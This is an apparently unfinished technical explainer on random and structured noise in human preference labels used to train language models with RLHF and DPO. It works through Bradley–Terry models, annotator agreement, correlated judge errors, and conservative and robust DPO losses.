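# Structured noise in human preference data, and whether smoothing methods still help

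## How human preferences train a policy, and what counts as noise

Human preference data record which of two outputs from an AI system a person judged better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to adjust the system, usually a language model, so that it produces more of what people chose. Some of the choices are wrong, and researchers call these errors noise. They have proposed many training methods that tolerate noise, including smoothing methods, which make the labels or scores less extreme. Most of these methods assume that errors fall at random, but real errors often follow a pattern because annotators share a taste or read the same question differently, or because someone corrupts the data on purpose. Patterned errors are structured noise, and it is much less clear that methods built for random errors help against them.

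### From one comparison to a trained policy

Suppose someone asks a language model why their bread failed to rise, and the model writes two responses. Response A names the two most likely causes in three lines, while response B covers every possible cause over a full page. An annotator, who may be a person or another model used in place of one, prefers A. The question (the prompt), the two responses and the label "A is better" form a preference pair.

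*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to use such a pair in training. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors compared responses, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each response a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model, called the policy in this setting, toward responses with high numbers.

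Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and makes the chance of preferring one response a sigmoid of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

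That difference is the reward margin. At a margin of 0 the choice is a coin toss, at 1 people choose the better response about 73% of the time, and at 3 about 95%. So even if A has the higher reward, the model expects some annotators to pick B. The reward model $r_\phi$ fits the recorded choices by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response that the label marks as the winner and $y_l$ is the loser. The loss is low when the winner scores far above the loser. Only differences count, and adding ten points to every response would change nothing.

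The policy then has to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it began. Its starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and the objective subtracts a penalty for distance from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why this penalty matters. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that moves too far from such text may find bad responses that score well. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The number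 β sets the penalty's strength. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, and as β grows without limit, the best policy becomes the reference policy (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*).

The main result of Rafailov and colleagues was that developers can skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each response's probability is its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the total is one. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reward that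 the policy $\pi_\theta$ implicitly assigns to a response. The loss then has the same form as the reward model's, with this implicit reward in place of $r_\phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

This method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and many of the noise-robust methods are modifications of it.

Noise affects training through the gradient of this loss. Each pair raises the probability of the labelled winner and lowers that of the loser, by an amount proportional to the weight $\sigma(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w))$. At the first step the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later, the weight falls to 0.12 for a pair where the labelled winner's implicit reward is 2 points above the loser's, and rises to 0.88 where it is 2 points below.

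Suppose the annotator in the bread example meant A but clicked B. As the policy learns from other pairs that short, direct answers are better, it increasingly favors A, and DPO gives the mislabeled pair more weight. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) identify this in *ROPO* as one way DPO can amplify noise. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting can make the language model degenerate.

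Developers often collect more than two responses to a prompt. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. Liang and colleagues use a version that keeps only two of the four.

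Other methods work with the whole group. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on. *ADPO* (Wang, 2025) starts from a target distribution over the group. It applies a softmax to the log-ratios between the policy and the reference policy, then trains the policy to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the target. In a scored group, an error is a score that is too high or too low, and one bad score can distort several comparisons.

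### What a label can be wrong about

A label is wrong only relative to some target. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, call a preference noisy when it disagrees with the ground truth, which could be, for example, the choices of domain experts. Their experiments use a large "gold" reward model as the ground truth. Real data have no gold model, and at least three targets could replace it.

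One standard for judging a label is the annotator's own considered view. By this standard, a label is wrong if the annotator misclicked or would choose differently after another look. The second case seems to be common. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected judgments from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%, though some of that may be deference. In a retest reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference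 had been slight. The sample is small, and because the scale allowed ties, some mismatches may be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

There may also be no considered view to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often give a rating only because someone asked for one. One annotator in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

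A population average is a different target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the short bread answer and 30 prefer the long one, the 30 have made no mistake. With their labels included, the Bradley–Terry model puts the reward margin at about 0.85, whereas 100 identical labels would push it toward infinity. But if the developer wants the policy to give the answer that most people prefer, those 30 labels favor the wrong one. The choice of population also matters. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model to a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

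Under a factual standard, a label can be wrong even if every annotator gives it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give the example of a label that prefers a response naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to one naming Canberra. Labels on control tasks can be checked in a similar way, against the task's own reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for two datasets from Adroit, a suite of simulated robot-hand tasks, and finds that 60% and 55% of the human labels contradict the reward. Guessing would give about 50%, so careless clicking alone is an unlikely explanation for the 60%. The annotators may have been judging something that the task reward does not measure.

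Researchers differ on what they count as noise, so a "30% noise rate" can mean quite different things in two papers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a common assumption that each pair has one stable probability of going either way, and that disagreement is noise around it. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a Bradley–Terry model generated 300,000 labels, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless counterparts. Gao and colleagues' definition counts those differing labels as noise. DPO, however, assumes that labels are drawn this way, and Chowdhury and colleagues count as noise only the flips that happen on top of such draws.

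### Random errors and structured errors

Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) noise consists of errors drawn independently from one fixed distribution, regardless of the content or the annotator. In its simplest form, every label has the same probability ε of being recorded as the reverse of the correct one. For example, if annotators accidentally press the wrong button once in twenty comparisons, the errors affect long and short answers equally, so they weaken the signal without favouring either.

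Structured noise consists of errors that are correlated because they depend on the content, the annotator, the time or an attacker's aim. For example, a team of annotators at the end of a long shift might pick whichever response looks longer. Their errors would all favor length, and the policy would learn that longer is better. Experimenters can also create such noise deliberately. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reverses labels according to response length, which teaches the policy that shorter is better.

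Structured noise has three main sources. Annotator bias, which most annotators or only some may have, pulls labels toward features such as length or confidence. Semantic ambiguity arises when reasonable people can read a prompt, criterion or pair in more than one way, as when "helpful" means informative to one annotator and comforting to another. In a label-flip attack, someone reverses selected labels to steer the trained policy.

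### How often annotators agree, and the 20 to 40% figure

Two people who label the same pair agree roughly three times in four. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of models that summarise Reddit posts, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time on one subset. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report agreement of 72.6 ± 1.5% among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3 ± 1.3% among a separate group. In *TaP* (2025), a project that generates preference data automatically, human agreement was close to 80% on 300 sampled pairs.

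Papers on robust training often quote an error rate instead, commonly 20 to 40%. Liang and colleagues give this range for preference noise "across various scenarios" and cite seven works. One is a paper by Gao and colleagues, and the other six are among the sources for its table of "noise rates", so the support is narrower than it looks. For human labels on MT-Bench, the table gives 19 to 37%, a range derived from Zheng and colleagues. They measured agreement between pairs of human judges, not error. The judges agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out and 63% when they were included, and subtracting these figures from 100 gives 19 and 37. The upper figure therefore includes as noise every case in which one judge declared a tie and the other did not.

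The disagreement rate would overstate the error rate even if every pair had one right answer. Suppose each annotator errs independently with probability ε. Two annotators disagree when exactly one errs, which happens with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. The InstructGPT labelers' disagreement rate of about 27% then implies an error rate of about 16%. Some real disagreement does behave like independent error, because in the summarisation study, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Where disagreement reflects differences in taste, annotators' error rate measured against their own views could be close to zero.

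Other estimates don't settle how much of the data is noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5 to 20%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that automatically flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 38.97% of HH-RLHF and 47.77% of SHP. It looks for labels that are hard to predict from the rest of the data, so it can flag sincere minority preferences as well as mistakes.

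Agreement can also hide errors. If two annotators both assume that longer responses are more careful, they will agree on every pair where that assumption misleads them. The language models used as annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate. They may be more accurate than people, or they may share the same biases, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

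## Random noise and structured noise compared

Independent random errors slow learning, but with enough comparisons a learner can still identify the better response. With structured errors, no number of comparisons may be enough. This difference follows from a short symmetry argument that covers all the usual models of random noise.

### Four models of random noise

The simplest model is the constant flip rate ε. If the better response would win an error-free comparison with probability $p$, it wins in the recorded data with probability

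$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

Random label flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply the better response's margin above a 50% win rate by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 10%, a 90% win rate becomes 82%.

The other three models put the error in the rewards instead. Each response gets a score equal to its true reward plus an error, and the label goes to the response with the higher score. Wang tests small simulated policies with three kinds of error:

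- Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, which Wang calls the clean condition.
- A Gaussian mixture, in which 95% of errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 10.
- Student-t errors, for example with 1.5 degrees of freedom, where the variance is infinite.

In these models the flip rate depends on the reward margin. With the Gaussian errors, the worse response gets the higher score 39% of the time at a margin of 0.2, 8% at a margin of 1 and 0.2% at a margin of 2. The Bradley–Terry model belongs to the same family, because it results from adding independent errors from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) to the two rewards and choosing the higher total.

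### Why random errors preserve the order

Suppose response A is better than response B by a margin $m > 0$, and their scores contain errors $e_A$ and $e_B$ drawn independently from the same distribution. Let $D = e_A - e_B$. Swapping the two errors turns $D$ into $-D$ but doesn't change their joint distribution, so $D$ is symmetric about zero, even if the errors themselves are skewed or have no finite mean.

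A wins when $D$ is above $-m$. That covers every case in which $D$ lies between $-m$ and $m$ and, by symmetry, half of the remaining cases:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,P\big(|D| < m\big)$$

The probability on the right is never zero. If we divide the number line into intervals shorter than $m$, at least one interval must have a positive chance of containing an error. That interval therefore has a positive chance of containing both errors, which would then differ by less than $m$. So the better response wins more than half the time, whatever the error distribution.

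Some departures from these assumptions are harmless. If a generous annotator adds two points to both responses' scores, $D$ stays the same. Errors with different spreads are also harmless if each is symmetric about zero. The argument fails when the errors tend to favor one response over the other.

If many people independently compare A with B, the share who choose A approaches the probability above, so a majority vote with enough voters picks A. Every pair of responses has the same error distribution, so one curve relates margin to win rate across the whole dataset. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks all the responses to a prompt correctly if each pair of them is compared equally often, even if the noise doesn't match the model's assumptions.

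Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that if a learned reward ranks all responses correctly, the optimal policy for that reward earns more true reward than the reference policy. They assume that the responses are not all equally good and that the reference policy gives each one a nonzero probability. The resulting policy may still not be the best one available, because noise also changes the size of the learned margins.

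### Why outliers matter less in comparisons

A binary label records only which score was higher. An error that puts A's score one point below B's therefore produces the same label, B, as an error that puts it a thousand points below.

Wang treats this as a weakness of hard labels, since a slight misjudgment counts as a full vote for the wrong response. But it also limits the effect of outliers, because even an extreme one can change only one vote. In the mixture model, outliers make the variance of a score about 21 times larger, but at a margin of 1 they raise the flip rate only from 8% to 12%.

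Numerical scores have no such protection. The extreme case is Cauchy noise, which is Student-t noise with one degree of freedom. The average of many independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging does not reduce the noise. Suppose 101 annotators score both responses, the true margin is 1, and each score has an independent Cauchy error with scale 1. The worse response then has the higher average score 35% of the time, the same as with one annotator. If each annotator instead votes for the response they scored higher, the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

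One extreme score can also dominate a training target. Wang's group method converts scores into target probabilities with a softmax. If an outlier puts one of eight responses 10 points above all the others, that response receives 99.97% of the target, even if it is the worst of the eight. Soft labels computed from noisy scores have a similar problem, because the least reliable measurements can produce the most confident labels. A measured difference of −0.2 gives response A a 45% chance of being better, while a difference of −20 gives it almost none.

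### One pair under four kinds of noise

In the bread example, suppose the true reward of the short response A is one point higher than that of the long response B. The table compares three kinds of random noise with one structured error, a 1.5-point bonus that every annotator gives B, perhaps because it is longer. The last column shows the margin by which a Bradley–Terry fit would favor A if it had unlimited labels for this pair.

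| Error in each score | One label is wrong | Majority of 5 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5 | 8% | 0.4% | almost never | 2.5 |
| Gaussian mixture, 5% with standard deviation 10 | 12% | 1.3% | almost never | 2.0 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 35% | 24% | 0.1% | 0.6 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5, plus a bonus of 1.5 for B | 76% | 91% | almost always | −1.2 |

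In the mixture row, about 90% of comparisons involve no outlier, and 7.9% of those come out wrong. The other 10% are close to coin tosses, with about 46% wrong, which brings the total to 11.6%. In the Cauchy row, the difference between two errors of scale 1 is Cauchy with scale 2, so the flip rate is $\tfrac12 - \arctan(\tfrac12)/\pi$, or about 35%.

The bonus does more damage than either kind of outlier, although it is only three times the standard deviation of the ordinary errors. It turns A's one-point lead into an average deficit of half a point, and B then wins 76% of comparisons. More data makes the wrong answer more certain, and with 101 labels the chance that A gets a majority is below one in a million. Label smoothing would bring the learned margin closer to zero but leave it negative.

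### How much data random flips cost

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, limits how often a majority vote is wrong when labels are flipped at random. If each of $n$ labels on a pair is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $\exp\!\big(-n(1-2\varepsilon)^2/2\big)$. To keep this bound fixed as $\varepsilon$ rises, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compared with having no flips, a 12% flip rate requires 1.7 times as many labels, a 35% rate 11 times as many, and a 45% rate 100 times as many.

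In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) find the same factor for preference training. Their analysis covers DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss. It describes the model after a limited number of training steps, as in practice, rather than after it has fitted the data completely. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, and that the two clusters have opposite correct answers. The parameter γ measures how tight the clusters are.

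If the clusters are far enough apart, their theorem bounds the share of new pairs that the trained model gets wrong. With $N$ training pairs and representations of dimension $d$, the error is at most a constant times $\exp\!\big(-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))\big)$, as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \tfrac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

The bound on the error is tiny when $d$ is in the thousands, as it is in current language models, unless the clusters are very loose. More data allows a flip rate closer to one half. For loose or poorly separated clusters, the number of pairs has to grow at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so clusters half as tight require about four times the data. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the labels contain no information and the expected error is 50%.

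Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, with random flip rates between 0 and 50%. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the dataset whose two clusters were 18.3 units apart than on the one whose clusters were 5.1 units apart. The distance depends on the model as well as the data. A smaller Llama model separated the clusters less and was less robust to flips.

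*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests a high rate of random flips at larger scale. In its simulation, Bradley–Terry randomness changed 33.6% of the labels. The paper measures how much true reward a policy can gain as the number of comparisons $M$ grows. The theory predicts that the gain rises roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $K$ limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy. For the smallest reward model, a $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy labels. For a model nearly three times as large, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%.

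The trend therefore held, though its exact shape is less certain because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's noisy results about equally well. These percentages describe the shape of the curve, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise reduced reward. A flip rate of one third is less serious here than it sounds, because Bradley–Terry randomness mostly flips labels for pairs with small margins, where choosing the wrong response loses little reward. The theorem behind the prediction assumes that labels follow the true rewards and are independent once those rewards are fixed, an assumption that a shared length bonus would violate.

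### Flip rates that depend on the content

Structured noise differs from random noise in that the flip rate can vary with the content, the flip rate can exceed one half for some pairs, and the errors can be correlated.

Some pairs are harder to judge than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$, so that the better response wins with probability $(1-\varepsilon_x)p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)$. They estimate this rate during training from the lengths of the two responses, the probability the policy assigns to their text, and the implicit rewards. They reason that annotators make more mistakes when text is long or hard to follow.

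*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies label noise whose flip rate varies from one input to another but does not depend on which class is correct. In preference data, the input is a pair of responses and the class is which of them is better. If every flip rate is below one half, the best possible classifier is the same for noisy and clean labels. The paper also shows that a classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times its excess error on noisy ones, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate for any input. That factor is 5 at a maximum rate of 40% and 50 at a maximum rate of 49%.

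This protection applies only to which response is more likely to win. Suppose a developer wants to keep only pairs where more than 80% of error-free labels would agree. A formula derived by Menon and colleagues gives a matching cutoff in the noisy data of 74% for pairs with a 10% flip rate and 56% for pairs with a 40% flip rate. The developer can't apply the right cutoff without knowing each pair's flip rate.

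The result also assumes a learner that can represent any classifier. A reward model cannot, because it gives each response a single score and predicts each preference from the difference between two scores. Suppose there are three responses, X, Y and Z, from best to worst, with 100 comparisons for each pair. X is so technical that annotators get 40% of its comparisons wrong, but they get only 5% wrong between Y and Z. X then wins 60 comparisons against Y and 60 against Z, for a total of 120. Y wins 40 against X and 95 against Z, for a total of 135. When all pairs have equally many comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so it puts Y above X, even though X beats Y head to head and no flip rate is above 40%. DPO's implicit reward has the same form, so DPO can make the same mistake.

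This cannot happen if every pair is compared equally often and the flip rate depends only on the margin, falling as the margin grows. Menon and colleagues prove a related result for classification, showing that noise that is highest near ties preserves the ranking of inputs by how likely they are to belong to a class. They also tested such noise on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often for digits that were easy to confuse. With 30% of the training labels wrong, ordinary ridge regression still classified 94% of the test images correctly.

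Some lopsided errors are harmless too. For example, an annotator may make more mistakes when the better response comes second. Nishimori and colleagues show that, for a reward model that judges pairs by the difference between two rewards, such errors are equivalent to a constant flip rate. If the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and the annotator is always right about those but wrong about half of the others, the equivalent rate is 10%. The equivalence fails if the position reveals something about the content, for example because one model's responses always come first. They also mention an annotator who always favors GPT-4's output over GPT-3.5's. The guarantee does not cover this case because it requires error rates below one half, and this annotator is always wrong when GPT-3.5's response is better.

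### Flip rates above one half

Once the flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, more labels strengthen the wrong conclusion. The factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is the same at a flip rate of 76% as at 24%, so in the bread example with the bonus, the learner settles on the wrong response as quickly as it would settle on the right one with 24% random flips.

An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by one point of true reward, the shorter one is better in half of the pairs, and every annotator gives the longer one a bonus of 1.5. The flip rate is 76% where the shorter response is better and about 0.02% where the longer one is, for an average of 38%. Im and Li remark that their theorem also applies when each pair has its own flip rate, with ε replaced by the average. That is reasonable if the rates are unrelated to the content, because their proof limits how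 many labels are wrong but not which ones. In this example, most labels are wrong in half of the pairs even though the average flip rate is only 38%. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can also make most labels wrong in a small group of pairs while barely changing the average.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove how much damage this does. For each input with two classes, they divide the correct class's lead over a coin toss in the noisy labels by its lead in the clean ones. Under constant flips this ratio is always $1-2\varepsilon$. It is zero, by definition, where the noisy majority is wrong. Suppose that is the case for a share $q$ of inputs and that the ratio is at least κ for the rest. Without further assumptions, every learning method has a worst-case excess error of at least

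$$\frac{q}{2} + \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. The paper also proves that ordinary training, which ignores the noise, comes close to this limit. In practice, large neural networks tend to memorise wrong labels, so the paper recommends fitting a simple classifier on features from a model that never saw those labels.

The simple classifier also reached 95.7% accuracy on a set of photographs in which human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images. The most common label was wrong for an estimated 4% of images at most. But those labels had ten categories, so mistakes could spread over nine wrong answers. If mistakes spread evenly, the correct category remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so the limit is 50%.

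If a pair's flip rate is known to be above 50%, a learner can reverse the label. The loss of Xu and colleagues does this. A pair's weight falls to zero as its estimated flip rate reaches 50%, and above that the gradient reverses and raises the probability of the response labelled as the loser.

Estimating the rate of flipped labels is the hard part, because different rates can produce the same labels. A 76% vote for B could mean that A is better and 76% of labels are flipped, or that B is better and 24% are flipped. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as a trusted sample or an assumption about what misleads annotators. Xu and colleagues' method relies on such an assumption, but its features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. It can therefore learn that a large difference in length makes a pair unreliable, but not that annotators lean toward the longer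 response.

### Correlated errors and the effective sample size

Errors can also be correlated, which leaves less information in the labels than their number suggests. If the errors in $n$ labels have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent errors. The labels are then worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

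independent ones. As $n$ grows, this effective sample size approaches $1/\rho$ and stops there.

The best measurements of correlated errors come from language models that act as annotators, because researchers can easily have many of them judge the same pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten such judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each. The ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were right on 91 to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On one category of prompts, treating every vote as independent made a difference between two sets of responses look statistically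 significant in 28% of samples where a test that allowed for the correlation found no significant difference.

Other panels show similar losses. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted a judgment as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The nine models were worth about two independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between judges of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback, which would limit a panel of any size to the equivalent of about 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges, respectively.

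Even a weak correlation matters when the difference in quality is small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many human judgments it takes to show that people prefer one model to another. If 56% of people prefer the better model, a study needs about 731 independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.001 would raise that to about 2,700 judgments. At 0.002, no number would be enough, because the effective sample size could never exceed 500.

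How much extra labels help depends on whether errors are shared within each annotator's labels or across all annotators. Suppose 40 annotators each label 1,000 pairs, and the errors in any two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05, while different annotators err independently. The 40,000 labels then carry about as much information as 785 labels with independent errors. More labels from the same annotators could raise that number to at most 800, while doubling the number of annotators would double it. If all annotators share an error, adding more annotators doesn't remove it.

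The average correlation can also fail to reveal shared bias. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges shares a weakness, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable. In the bread example, every annotator gives B the same bonus and the remaining errors are independent, so the correlation for that pair is zero even though each label has a 76% chance of being wrong. The shared bias shows up only across many pairs with known answers, where the annotators err together whenever the shorter response is slightly better.

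## Label smoothing and losses corrected for random flips

Developers who know or guess the share ε of their labels that was randomly flipped can build ε into the training loss. Two such losses are common with DPO. Conservative DPO makes every label less certain, while robust DPO is meant to undo the flips, and the two move the learned preference in opposite directions.

To see how, take one pair with responses A and B. Let $p$ be the share of recorded labels that favor A, and let $z$ be A's implicit reward minus B's. The model's predicted chance that A wins is then $\sigma(z)$, and plain DPO's average loss on the pair is

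$$-p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The loss on a pair is lowest when $\sigma(z)=p$, where $z$ is the margin in favor of A and $p$ is the share of labels that favor A. If 80% of labels favor A, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so $p$ is 0 or 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the direction of that label. This makes the policy overconfident, because it learns from a single label as if that label were certain.

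### Conservative DPO

Label smoothing is an older technique from classification that replaces a label of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$ and a label of 0 with $\varepsilon$. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, applied it to DPO in a 2023 note under the name conservative DPO. Write $\mathcal{L}_A$ for the DPO loss when the label is A and $\mathcal{L}_B$ for the loss when it is B. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, the smoothed loss for a pair labelled A is

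$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_A + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_B$$

A label for A now puts weight $1-\varepsilon$ on A winning, and a label for B puts weight $\varepsilon$ on it. Averaged over all labels, the loss is lowest at

$$\sigma(z) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

With ε at 0.1, a single label for A gives a target probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a margin of 2.2 instead of infinity. Each pair's gradient weight is the plain DPO weight minus ε, so it turns negative once the margin passes 2.2, and training then reduces the margin.

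This target has the same formula as a win rate after random flips. Conservative DPO therefore adds a second round of flips instead of undoing the first. At a flip rate of 10%, a true win rate of 90% appears in the data as 82%, and conservative DPO's target is 76%.

Chowdhury and colleagues show that the exact likelihood of a noisy label gives the loss $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-z)]$, and that moving the logarithm inside the sum produces the conservative loss. The conservative loss is never smaller than the exact one, but it has its minimum in a different place.

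Smoothing introduces this bias but makes the loss less sensitive to individual flips. Under random flips, plain DPO's loss on a pair has a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)z^2$. Smoothing multiplies that variance by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 0.64 at a flip rate of 10% and 0.04 at 40%.

### Robust DPO

Robust DPO starts from a different requirement. Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ that, averaged over the random flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The requirement gives two equations, one for each possible correct label:

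$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat{\mathcal{L}}_A + \varepsilon\hat{\mathcal{L}}_B = \mathcal{L}_A, \qquad \varepsilon\hat{\mathcal{L}}_A + (1-\varepsilon)\hat{\mathcal{L}}_B = \mathcal{L}_B$$

Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_B$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_A - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

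This is the robust, or noise-corrected, loss. Its minimum is at

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

when that value lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, it turns the recorded 82% back into 90%.

Removing the bias increases the variance. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ makes the variance from flips 1.6 times that of plain DPO at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times at 40%. If a pair has ten labels and ε is 0.4, changing one label to turn a 5–5 split into 6–4 moves the target from 50% to 100%. For policies that are linear in $d$ fixed features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ pairs. Robust DPO thus needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as for a majority vote.

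The correction also makes overconfidence worse. Each pair's gradient weight is the plain DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so it never falls below 0.125 when ε is 0.1, or below 2 when ε is 0.4. If a pair has a single label, its loss falls toward minus infinity as the margin grows. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the parameters are bounded. In practice, the pair's influence on other pairs and the end of training have to limit the margin.

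### When ε is misjudged

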